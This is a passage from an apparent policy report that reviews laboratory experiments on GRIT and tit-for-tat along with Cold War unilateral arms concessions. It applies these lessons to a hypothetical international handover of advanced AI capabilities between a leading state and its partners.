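Researchers can use game theory to work out when cooperation would last, but not whether a friendly gesture changes what a suspicious person does next. Psychologists began to test this in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, a volunteer plays the prisoner's dilemma many times against what appears to be another person but is really a script. The experimenters can vary the script to compare how people respond to different ways of making peace.

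### GRIT against scripted opponents

Pilisuk and Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal in *Inducing Trust* (1968), using a game modelled on an arms race in which players choose how far to disarm, not just whether to cooperate. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) described later versions in which some volunteers played against a script that matched their last move and others against a conciliatory one. Both scripts were markedly effective in moving people toward mutual disarmament, so this game gives no special support to Osgood's plan.

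Stronger support came from Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University who spent more than a decade testing GRIT. Most of these experiments lasted 30 rounds. The scripted player usually cooperated half the time for the first ten, followed the strategy under test for the next ten, and then cooperated every time.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reports an experiment in which 32 groups and 32 individuals each faced an opponent following one of four scripts. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced particular choices in advance, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. The second opponent played tit-for-tat without sending messages, the third made deceptive announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is useful because governments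 decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals.

GRIT's advantage disappeared toward the end, when all four scripts were cooperating in every round without announcing it, so its main benefit was producing cooperation sooner. Speed would matter in a handover, where the Leader's incentives may change within months, but it is a smaller achievement than producing cooperation that nothing else could.

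*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) describes a later experiment that first sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. During the middle ten rounds, the scripted player followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated every time. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Compared with the cooperators, the competitors also thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful, which fits Osgood's view that hostile behaviour comes partly from what people expect of others.

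The failure of constant cooperation is the more surprising part of this result. A stranger who suddenly starts to cooperate without explanation may look naive or seem to be setting a trap. Tit-for-tat faced a harder test than it would in a long relationship, because ten rounds give people little time to notice that the other player is copying their moves.

### Announcements, promises and exploitation

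GRIT combines several elements, so a script that uses all of them can't show which matter. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) varied only the message. After the tenth round, some of their 48 subjects received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note saying that the writer would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. A third group received no note.

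Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better. The difference was largest in the last ten rounds, when the script always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. Osgood expected something like this when he advised governments to invite a response without specifying it. A negotiated schedule is closer to the less effective conditional note, since each side promises to act if the other does. It may still be better for large steps, because the writer of the unconditional note risked only a few points.

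In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) varied strategy and communication separately. Forty men and forty women played a six-choice game, described as an arms race, against an opponent using either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall. GRIT with communication did better than any other combination, including tit-for-tat with communication, which is the fairest comparison. Communication also made people less likely to deceive the GRIT player.

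But people took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat, and Betz suggested that GRIT might need changes to prevent this. Adding tit-for-tat to GRIT is one obvious change, but it brought no advantage over GRIT alone in an experiment with 120 people.

Exploitation matters because these experiments usually measure how much the volunteer cooperates, not how well the peacemaker does, and more cooperation doesn't always mean a higher score for the peacemaker. With the payoffs of the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0 points), a peacemaker that always cooperates and persuades the other side to cooperate 60% of the time averages 1.8 points a round. A tit-for-tat player whose opponent cooperates at random half the time averages 2.25. The peacemaker gets more cooperation but scores less, although it still does better than the 1 point a round it would get from permanent hostility.

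The order of moves affects how exposed the peacemaker is. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as the scripted player. Those who chose second could have exploited each concession at no risk in that round. GRIT still produced more cooperation than a control script that cooperated half the time, whichever side went first. The difference lasted into the final ten rounds, when the script had stopped retaliating. This is encouraging for a Leader that has to make the first delivery, but the control was weak because a script that cooperates at random gives nobody a reason to cooperate with it.

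None of these experiments shows exactly how much retaliation a peacemaker needs, but evidence from pairs of real players suggests that some is necessary. Santa Barbara (1972), a doctoral thesis, looked at what pairs did before they settled into a stable pattern, and found that those who reached a high level of cooperation had combined cooperative signals with firmness. The psychologist Morton Deutsch tested a meeker strategy, turning the other cheek. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports a more automated replication of an earlier experiment. In the "Reformed Sinner" condition, where the scripted player had begun by being hostile, the strategy worked rather less well in the replication than in the original.

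A player that has made a conflict worse can still restore cooperation by explaining its change in behaviour. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, ran two studies with 200 people in total, in which a scripted player began by making the conflict worse. It ignored what the volunteer did, defected every time, or used threats to force cooperation that it then exploited. In the second study it sent threats, insults or challenges. In every case, a programme of carefully announced conciliation then brought people back to cooperation.

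In a further stage of the second study, the scripted player went back to competing without any announcement, and the volunteers quickly became highly competitive again. The trust they had built up over a run of kept promises did not last. In a handover, a history of export controls and hostile speeches need not prevent a fresh start, but two years of friendly exchanges may do very little to protect the Partners' goodwill once the Leader misses a delivery.

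Lindskold's 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* found broad laboratory support for GRIT. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, compared laboratory work with studies of relations between nations and recommended general reciprocity, with unilateral gestures to break out of mutual competition. In a handover, Patchen's advice would mean using GRIT to start the exchange and something closer to tit-for-tat once it was under way.

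These games also differ from the arms race in what the players know. An experimenter can print the points on a card, whereas governments have to guess what their rivals want. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, suggested that the nuclear arms race was better described as a "Perceptual Dilemma". *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) defines this as a situation in which each side likes mutual reductions best and most fears being the only one to disarm, but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. The 1993 paper supports this description with surveys in which members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and it proposes a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives as the remedy. If the Leader and the Partners are in this position, GRIT could help them more than it helps students in a true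 prisoner's dilemma.

### Axelrod's tournaments

GRIT beat tit-for-tat in several of these experiments, yet tit-for-tat is much better known. This is largely because of two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He ranked the programs by their own scores, so being exploited by others lowered a program's rank.

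The first tournament had 14 entries, mostly from academics who studied such games, plus a program that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist and mathematician Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of 504 points a game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 each. The second tournament attracted 62 entries, whose designers knew how the first had turned out. This time each round had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to cheat on the final move. Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

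Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the other player has. It won by doing nearly as well as its opponent in game after game, many of them highly cooperative. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect, including tit-for-tat, took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the rest averaged 401. Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving after one round, and following a pattern simple enough for others to recognise.

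A program's ranking depended on which other programs entered. A more forgiving program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It finished 24th in the second because other programs exploited its delay in retaliating.

A tournament also rewards good average results against dozens of opponents, so a program that loses badly to a few cheats can recover by doing well with everyone else. The Leader has one set of Partners and one handover, so it can't make up for a disastrous exchange in a later game. The 14 and 62 entries are also small samples of the strategies people could invent, though it helps that the second group had the chance to look for a way to beat tit-for-tat and didn't find one.

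### How one mistake becomes a feud

One entry in the first tournament, called JOSS, played tit-for-tat but occasionally defected without provocation. In its game against tit-for-tat, it did so on the sixth move. Tit-for-tat retaliated on the next move, JOSS retaliated on the one after, and they kept alternating defections. After JOSS's second unprovoked defection, on the 25th move, both defected for the rest of the game because neither program had a way to restore cooperation.

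An honest mistake has the same effect. Suppose the Leader and the Partners both play tit-for-tat, and the Partners accidentally miss a delivery in round 2. The table compares what happens next with what happens under "contrite" tit-for-tat, a variant in which a side that defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back.

| Round | Leader and Partners, ordinary tit-for-tat | Leader and Partners, contrite tit-for-tat |
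|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 2 | Leader cooperates, Partners defect by accident | Leader cooperates, Partners defect by accident |
| 3 | Leader retaliates, Partners cooperate | Leader retaliates, Partners cooperate |
| 4 | Leader cooperates, Partners retaliate | Both cooperate |
| 5 | Leader retaliates, Partners cooperate | Both cooperate |

Ordinary tit-for-tat continues like this until another accident happens, which is as likely to leave both sides defecting as to restore cooperation. In a long enough game, the two sides spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. This is true however rare mistakes are, although when they are very rare, retaliation takes a long time to begin.

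"Generous" tit-for-tat solves the problem by ignoring some defections at random. If each side overlooks one in ten, a run of retaliation lasts about ten rounds on average, and if each overlooks one in three, it lasts about three. With these points, one in three is the most a side can safely overlook, because a partner that knows it overlooks more can gain by alternating between cooperation and defection.

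Bendor, Kramer and Stout tested such strategies in *When in Doubt* (1991), a computer tournament in which random disturbances made each player's cooperation look larger or smaller than intended. Tit-for-tat finished in the lower half of the field. Strategies that gave back somewhat more than they seemed to receive did well, because they did not treat a small shortfall as hostile.

Wu and Axelrod compared the two remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), using the programs from Axelrod's second tournament and adding random errors. Generous tit-for-tat was very effective against these programs, whose designers had not prepared for errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better when the others had adapted to errors, since it restored cooperation quickly without letting cheats exploit it. But contrition can repair only a side's own mistakes, so a feud still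 begins if the other side errs and is not contrite.

People seem to discover some of this on their own. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had volunteers play repeated games in which the computer sometimes changed their moves. When the rewards made lasting cooperation possible, the successful strategies left a first defection unpunished, and many involved trying to restore cooperation after punishing a later one.

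Cooperation can break down, however, if a partner is too erratic. With the points above, steady cooperation is the best reply only to a partner that returns the other side's last move in at least 80% of rounds. Between 67% and 80%, alternating between cooperation and defection scores best, and below that, defecting every time does. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that reciprocated with one of two probabilities, chosen so that a different reply was best against each. Their rate of cooperation varied in the direction that rational play predicts. If agencies in the Leader's capital keep acting at cross purposes, its partners may therefore stop cooperating because they can't tell whether the Leader responds in kind.

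A handover would have plenty of accidents, such as a late shipment of chips or a faulty reading from a network tap. Generosity does the Leader little harm if the Partners miss one monthly report, but more if the Leader has already disclosed a training method and received nothing in return. A cheat can also exploit generosity by presenting a deliberate violation as an accident. Contrition is harder to exploit this way, but it requires both sides to agree on who made the mistake. If a faulty sensor shows a violation when the Partners know they complied, they will see the Leader's retaliation as the first offence. Good verification therefore catches cheats and also lets honest parties know when they owe the other side an apology.

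### Experiments on starting small

In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson studied the size of the steps. Pairs played the prisoner's dilemma twice, and the experimenters varied how the total stakes were split between the rounds. In both the theory and the experiment, it was best to put most of the stakes, but not all, in the second round. As in Kydd's model, a first round that is too small reveals little about the partner.

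In a 2019 follow-up, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let the players divide the stakes themselves. The players learned to start small, and their gains were larger than when the experimenters imposed the same division, perhaps because agreeing to start small is a sign of good faith. On this evidence, a timetable that the Leader and the Partners work out together could do better than an identical one that a mediator imposes.

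An experiment with only two rounds can't test whether it is better to raise the stakes gradually or in one jump. Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher tested this in *One Step at a Time* (2020). Groups played a game in which everyone gained if all the members contributed, but contributors lost out if anyone held back. The experimenters assigned some groups to high stakes from the start, some to low stakes that jumped to high ones after a few rounds, and the rest to stakes that rose a little at a time. Once all the groups were playing for high stakes, those whose stakes had risen gradually were the most successful.

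Starting well at low stakes was therefore not enough, since the groups that jumped to higher stakes had also started well. This result counts against designs that go straight from metered access to model weights, and it supports releasing the weights of older models first.

The number of participants can also grow gradually. Large groups almost always fail at coordination games in which the least committed member determines everyone's reward. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber began with pairs, who coordinate easily, and added people one or a few at a time until there were twelve. Some of these groups cooperated at a high level that groups starting at full size did not reach. Newcomers knew how the group had behaved before they joined. A Leader might likewise begin with a few Partners and admit others later, provided that it showed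 them the group's record.

The last two experiments used assurance games with many players, in which no player could gain by cheating a cooperating group. They show that gradual growth helps when the obstacle is doubt about whether others will cooperate. Only the two-round experiments included a temptation to cheat, and they kept it proportional to the stakes. A Leader's temptation to cheat, by contrast, may grow much faster than the value of what it has promised.

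### Unequal power and surprise attacks

In most of these games the two sides are equally strong, but bargaining tends to be rougher when they are not. Deutsch's report includes an experiment, run at eight sites in Europe and the United States, in which people bluffed somewhat more when one side had more power. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, argued from a series of experiments and related research that parties with unequal power use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones than equals do.

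Lawler adds that the total power in a relationship also matters. Two sides that can badly harm each other, or that depend heavily on each other, tend to be more conciliatory than two sides that have little need for the relationship. A Leader could therefore improve the bargaining by making its Partners stronger, for instance by placing data centres on their soil, without weakening itself in every respect. By the same reasoning, a Leader that stops needing foreign chips could worsen the bargaining, because the change makes power more unequal and also reduces the total.

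Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found that when players made their own demands, conflict was more likely the more unequal their fighting strengths were. When a mediator made the proposal instead, the balance of power had no effect on the likelihood of conflict. This is in tension with the finding that people do better with stakes they have divided themselves. But that finding came from an experiment with equal players, and a weaker party may have more use for a draft that the stronger one didn't write.

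In most of these games, a player can recover from betrayal by playing the next round. Pilisuk's arms-race game was an exception, because some versions allowed a "sudden death" surprise attack. Players launched these attacks out of fear of the other side, even when they had almost no chance of success. Other versions let players request or refuse weapons inspections before the move that determined their payoffs. Inspection let players communicate their intentions, but they also used it to deceive. In a handover, similar fear could lead Partners to attack the Leader's data centres even though they expected to fail. Early steps should therefore reduce the fear of a sudden move as well as build a record of good behaviour.

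The volunteers in all these experiments played for points or modest sums, and their power stayed the same throughout. A limit of the GRIT experiments that matters more for a handover is that they tested only the Partners' side of the problem, which is whether people respond to someone who makes concessions and keeps promises. The peacemaker kept its promises because the experimenters had scripted it to. Testing the Leader's side would require giving real players a growing reward for walking out and seeing how many stayed to the end.

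## Cold War concessions that were and were not returned

Governments have tried steps like Osgood's with far more at stake than in the experiments. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway 1998) surveys American and Soviet attempts since 1953 and sorts them by strategy. GRIT and tit-for-tat both let the rival choose its reply. Under a third strategy, conditional reciprocity, the initiator names what it wants in return and takes its own step only if it gets it. The table covers the cases scholars use most often to test GRIT, plus two earlier attempts that broke down in 1961.

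| Case | Steps | Response | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | In April 1955, Moscow agrees to end the occupation if Austria becomes neutral | The Western powers sign the treaty on 15 May and withdraw too | Easy, since the troops leave in plain view | A neutral Austria, and a summit in Geneva in July |
| Khrushchev's troop cuts | Moscow cuts more than two million men between 1953 and 1961 | No cooperative response | No agreed checks | Khrushchev abandons the latest cuts in 1961 |
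| First test moratorium | Moscow stops nuclear tests in March 1958 | Washington stops in November | Largely possible from a distance | Both resume in 1961 |
| Kennedy's initiative | On 10 June 1963, Kennedy halts atmospheric tests and calls for a treaty | Moscow pauses its tests and agrees to a hotline within ten days | Largely possible from a distance for tests, none for later cutbacks | A partial test ban within two months, and small mutual cuts into 1964 |
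| Gorbachev's test moratorium | Moscow stops testing in August 1985 and extends the halt several times | Washington goes on testing | Largely possible from a distance | Moscow resumes in February 1987 |
| Gorbachev's troop cuts | On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announces a cut of 500,000 troops | NATO makes concessions from May 1989 | No agreed checks until the 1990 treaty | A treaty on conventional forces in November 1990 |
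| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Bush announces withdrawals on 27 September 1991 and more measures on 28 January 1992 | Gorbachev replies on 5 October, Yeltsin on 29 January | None | The two sides withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons |

### Austria and the ignored troop cuts

Four powers had occupied Austria since the end of the Second World War. After Stalin died in March 1953, the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, proposed that the country promise to join no military bloc. According to the reference site Country Studies, the Western allies disliked a further suggestion, permanent neutrality, and Moscow wanted to settle Germany's future first. Two years later, Moscow dropped that condition and insisted only on neutrality in talks with Raab's government. The following month, the foreign ministers signed the treaty to end the occupation.

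*Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (Larson, 1987) uses the treaty to study how the superpowers avoided crises, a subject scholars had written much less about than how they managed them. Bunn and Holloway, citing Larson, describe Soviet policy after Stalin's death as similar to GRIT. They credit that policy with reducing American distrust enough to make the treaty and the Geneva summit possible.

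Moscow had other motives too. Reviewing earlier research in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, Bischof (1992) reports that some historians trace the concessions to Khrushchev's victory in the struggle to succeed Stalin, which ended a policy of never giving up territory gained in the war. Mueller, in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence*, finds that the Kremlin wanted to use Austria as a showcase to tempt other Western states into neutrality. The withdrawal was nearly irreversible, since the Soviet army could return only by invading, but the Soviet Union gave up only its zone in one small country and none of its weapons.

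Khrushchev's troop cuts were much larger but got nothing in return. The Eisenhower administration called them propaganda and said they were "forced on the USSR by economic conditions". This was partly true, since Khrushchev wanted the men for farms and factories. He also boasted about Soviet missiles and told the West that communism would bury it, which broke Osgood's rule against mixing threats with concessions. In 1961, with Khrushchev pressing the West over Berlin, Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves. Khrushchev then abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

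Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, used American archives to study nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and found that American officials judged five correctly and misread four, including the Austrian treaty and the 1956 troop cuts. How much the Soviet state gave up did not explain the difference. Bowen argues that officials believe a rival when its leaders risk their own political position, for instance by acting against the interests of their armed forces. By this standard, a Leader's offer would be most convincing if its own generals and AI companies objected to it, but they are also best placed to stop it.

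### The Kennedy experiment

In a speech at American University a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy called for a relaxation of tensions and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. According to Matthew Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), the Soviet authorities stopped jamming Western radio so that their citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed it in full. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.

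That autumn both governments supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Over the following months they trimmed their military budgets and production of bomb material, and withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from Germany. Officials consulted informally before each cutback, but nobody verified them. Khrushchev called the practice "a policy of reciprocal example".

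The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named the episode in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, and judged it a success because the Soviet Union had replied in proportion, at least in the short run. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* points out that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. The exchange faded after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964 and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam.

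Matthew Bunn says Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. Bidgood found slight evidence of this in Kennedy's papers, which list a copy of Osgood's book sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The book evidently reached the White House, but the list doesn't show that anyone there read it.

The episode is a less clear test of GRIT than its fame suggests. The speech had the tone Osgood wanted, but the test halt was conditional, and Bunn and Holloway classify it as conditional reciprocity. They also believe secret talks preceded every successful measure of this kind in the 1960s. The treaty took only six weeks partly because the two governments had been arguing about a test ban since 1958. They had repeatedly failed to agree on inspections inside each other's territory, and solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

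The crisis over Cuba is another possible explanation. In the 1950s Washington had ignored Soviet troop cuts far larger than anything either side offered in 1963, and the first test moratorium had collapsed. After the two countries came close to nuclear war, modest gestures got quick replies. Shared fright may have been enough to cause this change. Communication had also improved, because the United States stopped refusing regular secret talks in 1961. The crisis led to more of those talks, so the two causes are hard to separate. A Leader could not produce either one by following Osgood's rules.

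### One refusal and one slow reply

Gorbachev's test moratorium lasted a year and a half, and the Reagan administration never joined it. Osgood's rule of persisting without a reply did not help here. The political scientist Alexander George thought the moratorium was too conditional to count as GRIT, since Moscow asked the United States to stop testing as well. But defenders of a strategy can always find such a flaw in a failed case, and Kennedy's halt to testing was conditional in the same way.

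A parallel Soviet offer got a better response. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Gorbachev later continued a halt in testing them. The administration replied with a test of its own in 1985. The next year, however, Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and it kept some form of this restriction until 1995. So even when a government's leaders ignore a concession, others may return it. The Partners' parliaments, companies and scientists might do this in a handover.

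Gorbachev's troop cuts come closest to GRIT as Osgood designed it. In a speech to the United Nations, he promised to cut 500,000 troops within two years, whatever happened in the East-West talks on conventional forces. The plan included withdrawing six tank divisions, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO had never asked for so much in 14 years of negotiation. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said the cuts, if carried out, would practically eliminate the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe. Other Warsaw Pact countries then announced their own cuts, and the Pact published data on its forces that NATO had sought for years.

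NATO's replies were smaller and came later. In May 1989 it offered to limit combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It also gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany, and in July 1990 it declared nuclear weapons a last resort. Soviet generals complained that the West had refused to cut its navies, where it was furthest ahead. By then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union had agreed to take all its forces out of Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Many of Gorbachev's conservative critics supported the attempted coup of August 1991.

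Bunn and Holloway think these cuts had more important long-term results than any other measure they studied, and they wonder whether asking for something specific in return would have protected Gorbachev from criticism at home. The sequence of events ended the military confrontation in Europe, but it was much less favorable for the Soviet Union, which set out to remove some of its tanks and within three years had lost its allies and then ceased to exist. The troop cuts were only one cause among many, but the example is unlikely to reassure a government that is thinking of giving away a lead in AI.

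### Why 1991 moved so quickly

In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The United States planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a plan to withdraw more than 10,000 weapons. Both leaders also took their strategic bombers off alert. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest drop ever over so short a period.

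Bunn and Holloway found it hard to believe that the two governments hadn't consulted beforehand. But according to Koch, Moscow and America's closest allies heard of the plan only hours before Bush announced it. Only the proposals for talks and a formal agreement required an answer from the other side, so the withdrawals fit Osgood's plan fairly well.

Several things made this speed possible. Bush could move weapons as commander-in-chief without asking the Senate, and could have reversed the first withdrawals if Moscow had done nothing. Nobody had to agree on definitions or starting numbers, which had taken most of the negotiators' time on the conventional forces treaty. After the failed coup, Washington also feared that Moscow would lose control of tactical weapons across the Soviet republics. Moscow shared that worry and had already begun to withdraw some of them, so part of what looked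 like a Soviet reply was under way before Bush spoke.

This was close to the assurance game in the earlier tables, because both governments were glad to be rid of the weapons and neither gained much by secretly keeping more. The last stage of a handover would probably be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

Moving quickly left the two sides uncertain about whether the pledges were being kept. By 1998 they still had no comprehensive way to account for the warheads dismantled or the bomb material recovered from them. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, notes that because the pledges are neither legally binding nor verifiable, it is difficult to establish whether the countries have complied or intend to keep complying. Without an agreed starting count, later inspectors could not fully settle the question. A Leader that wants to move quickly could at least record what it holds before the first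 step, even if the Partners can't check every item until later.

### How often states return a gesture

Famous episodes don't show how often governments return each other's gestures. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) examines how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another between 1948 and 1989. It uses event data, which researchers produce by scoring each act in press reports by how friendly or hostile it was. Adding up a month's scores, with hostile acts counted as negative, gives one country's net cooperation towards another. Statistical models can then estimate how much of a country's behaviour follows from its own recent habits and how much from what the others have just done.

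Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among all three powers, and relations that improved over the decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman described each country's behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Because of routine, a ministry may respond to a single gesture by carrying on as before. This is one reason to expect GRIT, with its repeated steps and explicit invitations, to do better than tit-for-tat. In Goldstein and Freeman's simulations, the most effective strategy was a version of GRIT in which the initiator steadily became more cooperative. The simulations assume that the estimated habits stay the same, and they don't show that a government has used this strategy.

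Gorbachev's policy has been described as a super-version of GRIT. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff tested this in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, using 504 months of event data. Soviet net cooperation towards the United States rose abruptly by about 35 points a month when Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and stayed higher. It showed no significant further change in the months when Moscow announced its main unilateral steps. The data also gave little support to the view that Reagan's toughness changed Soviet behaviour, since American policy had already become much more hostile under Carter.

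The result counts against GRIT less than it seems. Schneider and colleagues measured Soviet behaviour, but GRIT is supposed to change the behaviour of the other side, here the United States. They also treated each initiative as a one-month event and Gorbachev's leadership as a permanent change, so any effect that built up slowly would be attributed to his leadership. The study does suggest that a change of leader mattered more to Soviet policy than any particular initiative.

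Reciprocity varied widely between American presidencies. Under Truman, each extra point of American cooperation was associated with 0.56 points of Soviet cooperation in the same month. The figure fell to 0.25 under Eisenhower and 0.03 under Johnson, then reached 0.46 under Reagan, with another 0.21 in the following month. Same-month figures can't show which government was responding to the other. Even so, the near-zero figure under Johnson makes it hard to argue that the Kennedy experiment created a lasting habit.

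Reciprocity can also keep two sides hostile. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (2001), Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues studied 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly every pair with a sustained conflict. It didn't predict whether a pair would become more cooperative in the long run. States that did become more cooperative had been responding to each other, to the United States or to both, but so had many that never did.

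### Explaining the successes

Economic decline explains part of Gorbachev's restraint. Snyder (1988) observed that Gorbachev's new military ideas served domestic reform, and that Gorbachev believed concessions could defuse American hostility. Khrushchev had economic motives too, and the United States used them as a reason to ignore his cuts. So a state's need to save money may explain why it makes concessions, but not whether its rival returns them. Bowen's emphasis on political risk better explains the rival's response, because Gorbachev's cuts visibly angered the Soviet military.

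The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Of the nine measures that Bunn and Holloway classify, only three resemble GRIT: Khrushchev's troop cuts, Gorbachev's troop cuts and Bush's withdrawals. Khrushchev's cuts failed. The other two succeeded after tensions had fallen a long way, though Osgood designed GRIT for times when tensions were high. Most of the successful measures were conditional. Leaders find conditional measures easier to defend at home, and prior talks reduce the chance of embarrassment if the other side doesn't respond.

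Even this list leaves out some failures, such as Carter's attempt to get something for cancelling the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. The Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel, so the United States wanted a concession in another field. The Soviets proposed that both sides renounce the weapon, which would have required them to give up nothing, and the United States refused. In the end, it did not deploy the bomb in Germany anyway. A Leader may often face this difficulty, since it will be offering things that its Partners don't have.

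Horowitz had complained in 1965 that the strategy of unilateral initiatives lacked a theory. Its supporters needed a reason to expect the Soviet Union to reciprocate, and he thought they had based theirs on the idea that the American and Soviet systems were growing alike. But two countries can make similar goods in similar factories and still compete for power, perhaps more fiercely than before. He nevertheless counted the hotline and the test ban as successes for the strategy.

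Later research partly answered the complaint. Schneider and colleagues cite a formal study by George Downs and David Rocke in which large gestures tend to work when the rival probably doesn't prefer continued conflict, the rival can read the signal clearly, and the initiator's leader can wait for results. All three conditions more or less held in 1988. Waiting for results would be the hardest condition to meet with a fast-moving technology.

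### Proposals to revive reassurance

Matthew Bunn and Bidgood want to apply these lessons to Russia. Bidgood, writing during the Covid pandemic, expected military budgets to shrink and saw this as an opportunity for self-restraint. Bidgood also thought voluntary steps could suit countries with different kinds of weapons better than a treaty with equal limits. Bunn suggested that the United States take some missiles off alert, promise not to station missiles within a few minutes' flight of Moscow or Beijing, and let Russian or Chinese experts monitor experiments on American warheads. In Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* (2022), Pilisuk, who had tested GRIT in the laboratory, proposed reducing the danger of the war in Ukraine through steps such as gradually easing sanctions.

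Bunn acknowledged an important difference from 1963. The Soviet missiles had left Cuba by the time Kennedy spoke, whereas Russia was still fighting in Ukraine. Scores of countries had joined a recent American initiative by pledging not to test missiles that destroy satellites, but by June 2023 neither Russia nor China had.

Carla Freeman's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025) recommends starting with easy unilateral steps and moving on to harder ones. The United States could restate its support for a peaceful settlement over Taiwan and make its patrols more predictable, while China could show that it will use military hotlines. Freeman judges that talks on the military use of AI would be easy for China but politically difficult for the United States, because they would go against years of export controls.

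Most of the easier steps on these lists require little more than a leader's statement. They could make an accidental clash less likely, which is a good enough reason to take them, but they are poor evidence of intentions, for the reason Kydd gave about very small steps. Carla Freeman also expects Beijing to hesitate before investing in a process that Trump might abandon. That worry would apply even more to a handover lasting several years.

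### What neither superpower gave up

Carla Freeman points out that the Cold War rivals had reached rough strategic parity, which made them more willing to accept limits. The United States had many more nuclear weapons in 1963, but each side could already do the other terrible damage. If one side cheated, the other could resume what it had stopped, as the United States did soon after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Partners that had closed their AI projects would find restarting them much harder.

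The concessions also left both countries' nuclear deterrents intact. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so both countries could keep developing warheads. Gorbachev's 1988 cuts were to conventional forces. Bush kept the strategic warheads on American submarines and a few hundred bombs in Western Europe. The Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe comes closest to a transfer of control, and Moscow could survive it militarily because its long-range missiles still protected the country.

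An American or Chinese Leader would also keep its nuclear weapons after sharing its AI. If Fearon is right that AI won't be able to disable those weapons, keeping them might make the loss of its lead bearable. But if a government came to believe that the next model could disable them, sharing it would be less like bringing home artillery shells and more like giving a rival the means to destroy its submarines, and neither superpower offered anything like that in these exchanges.

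## Phased weapons reductions under treaty schedules

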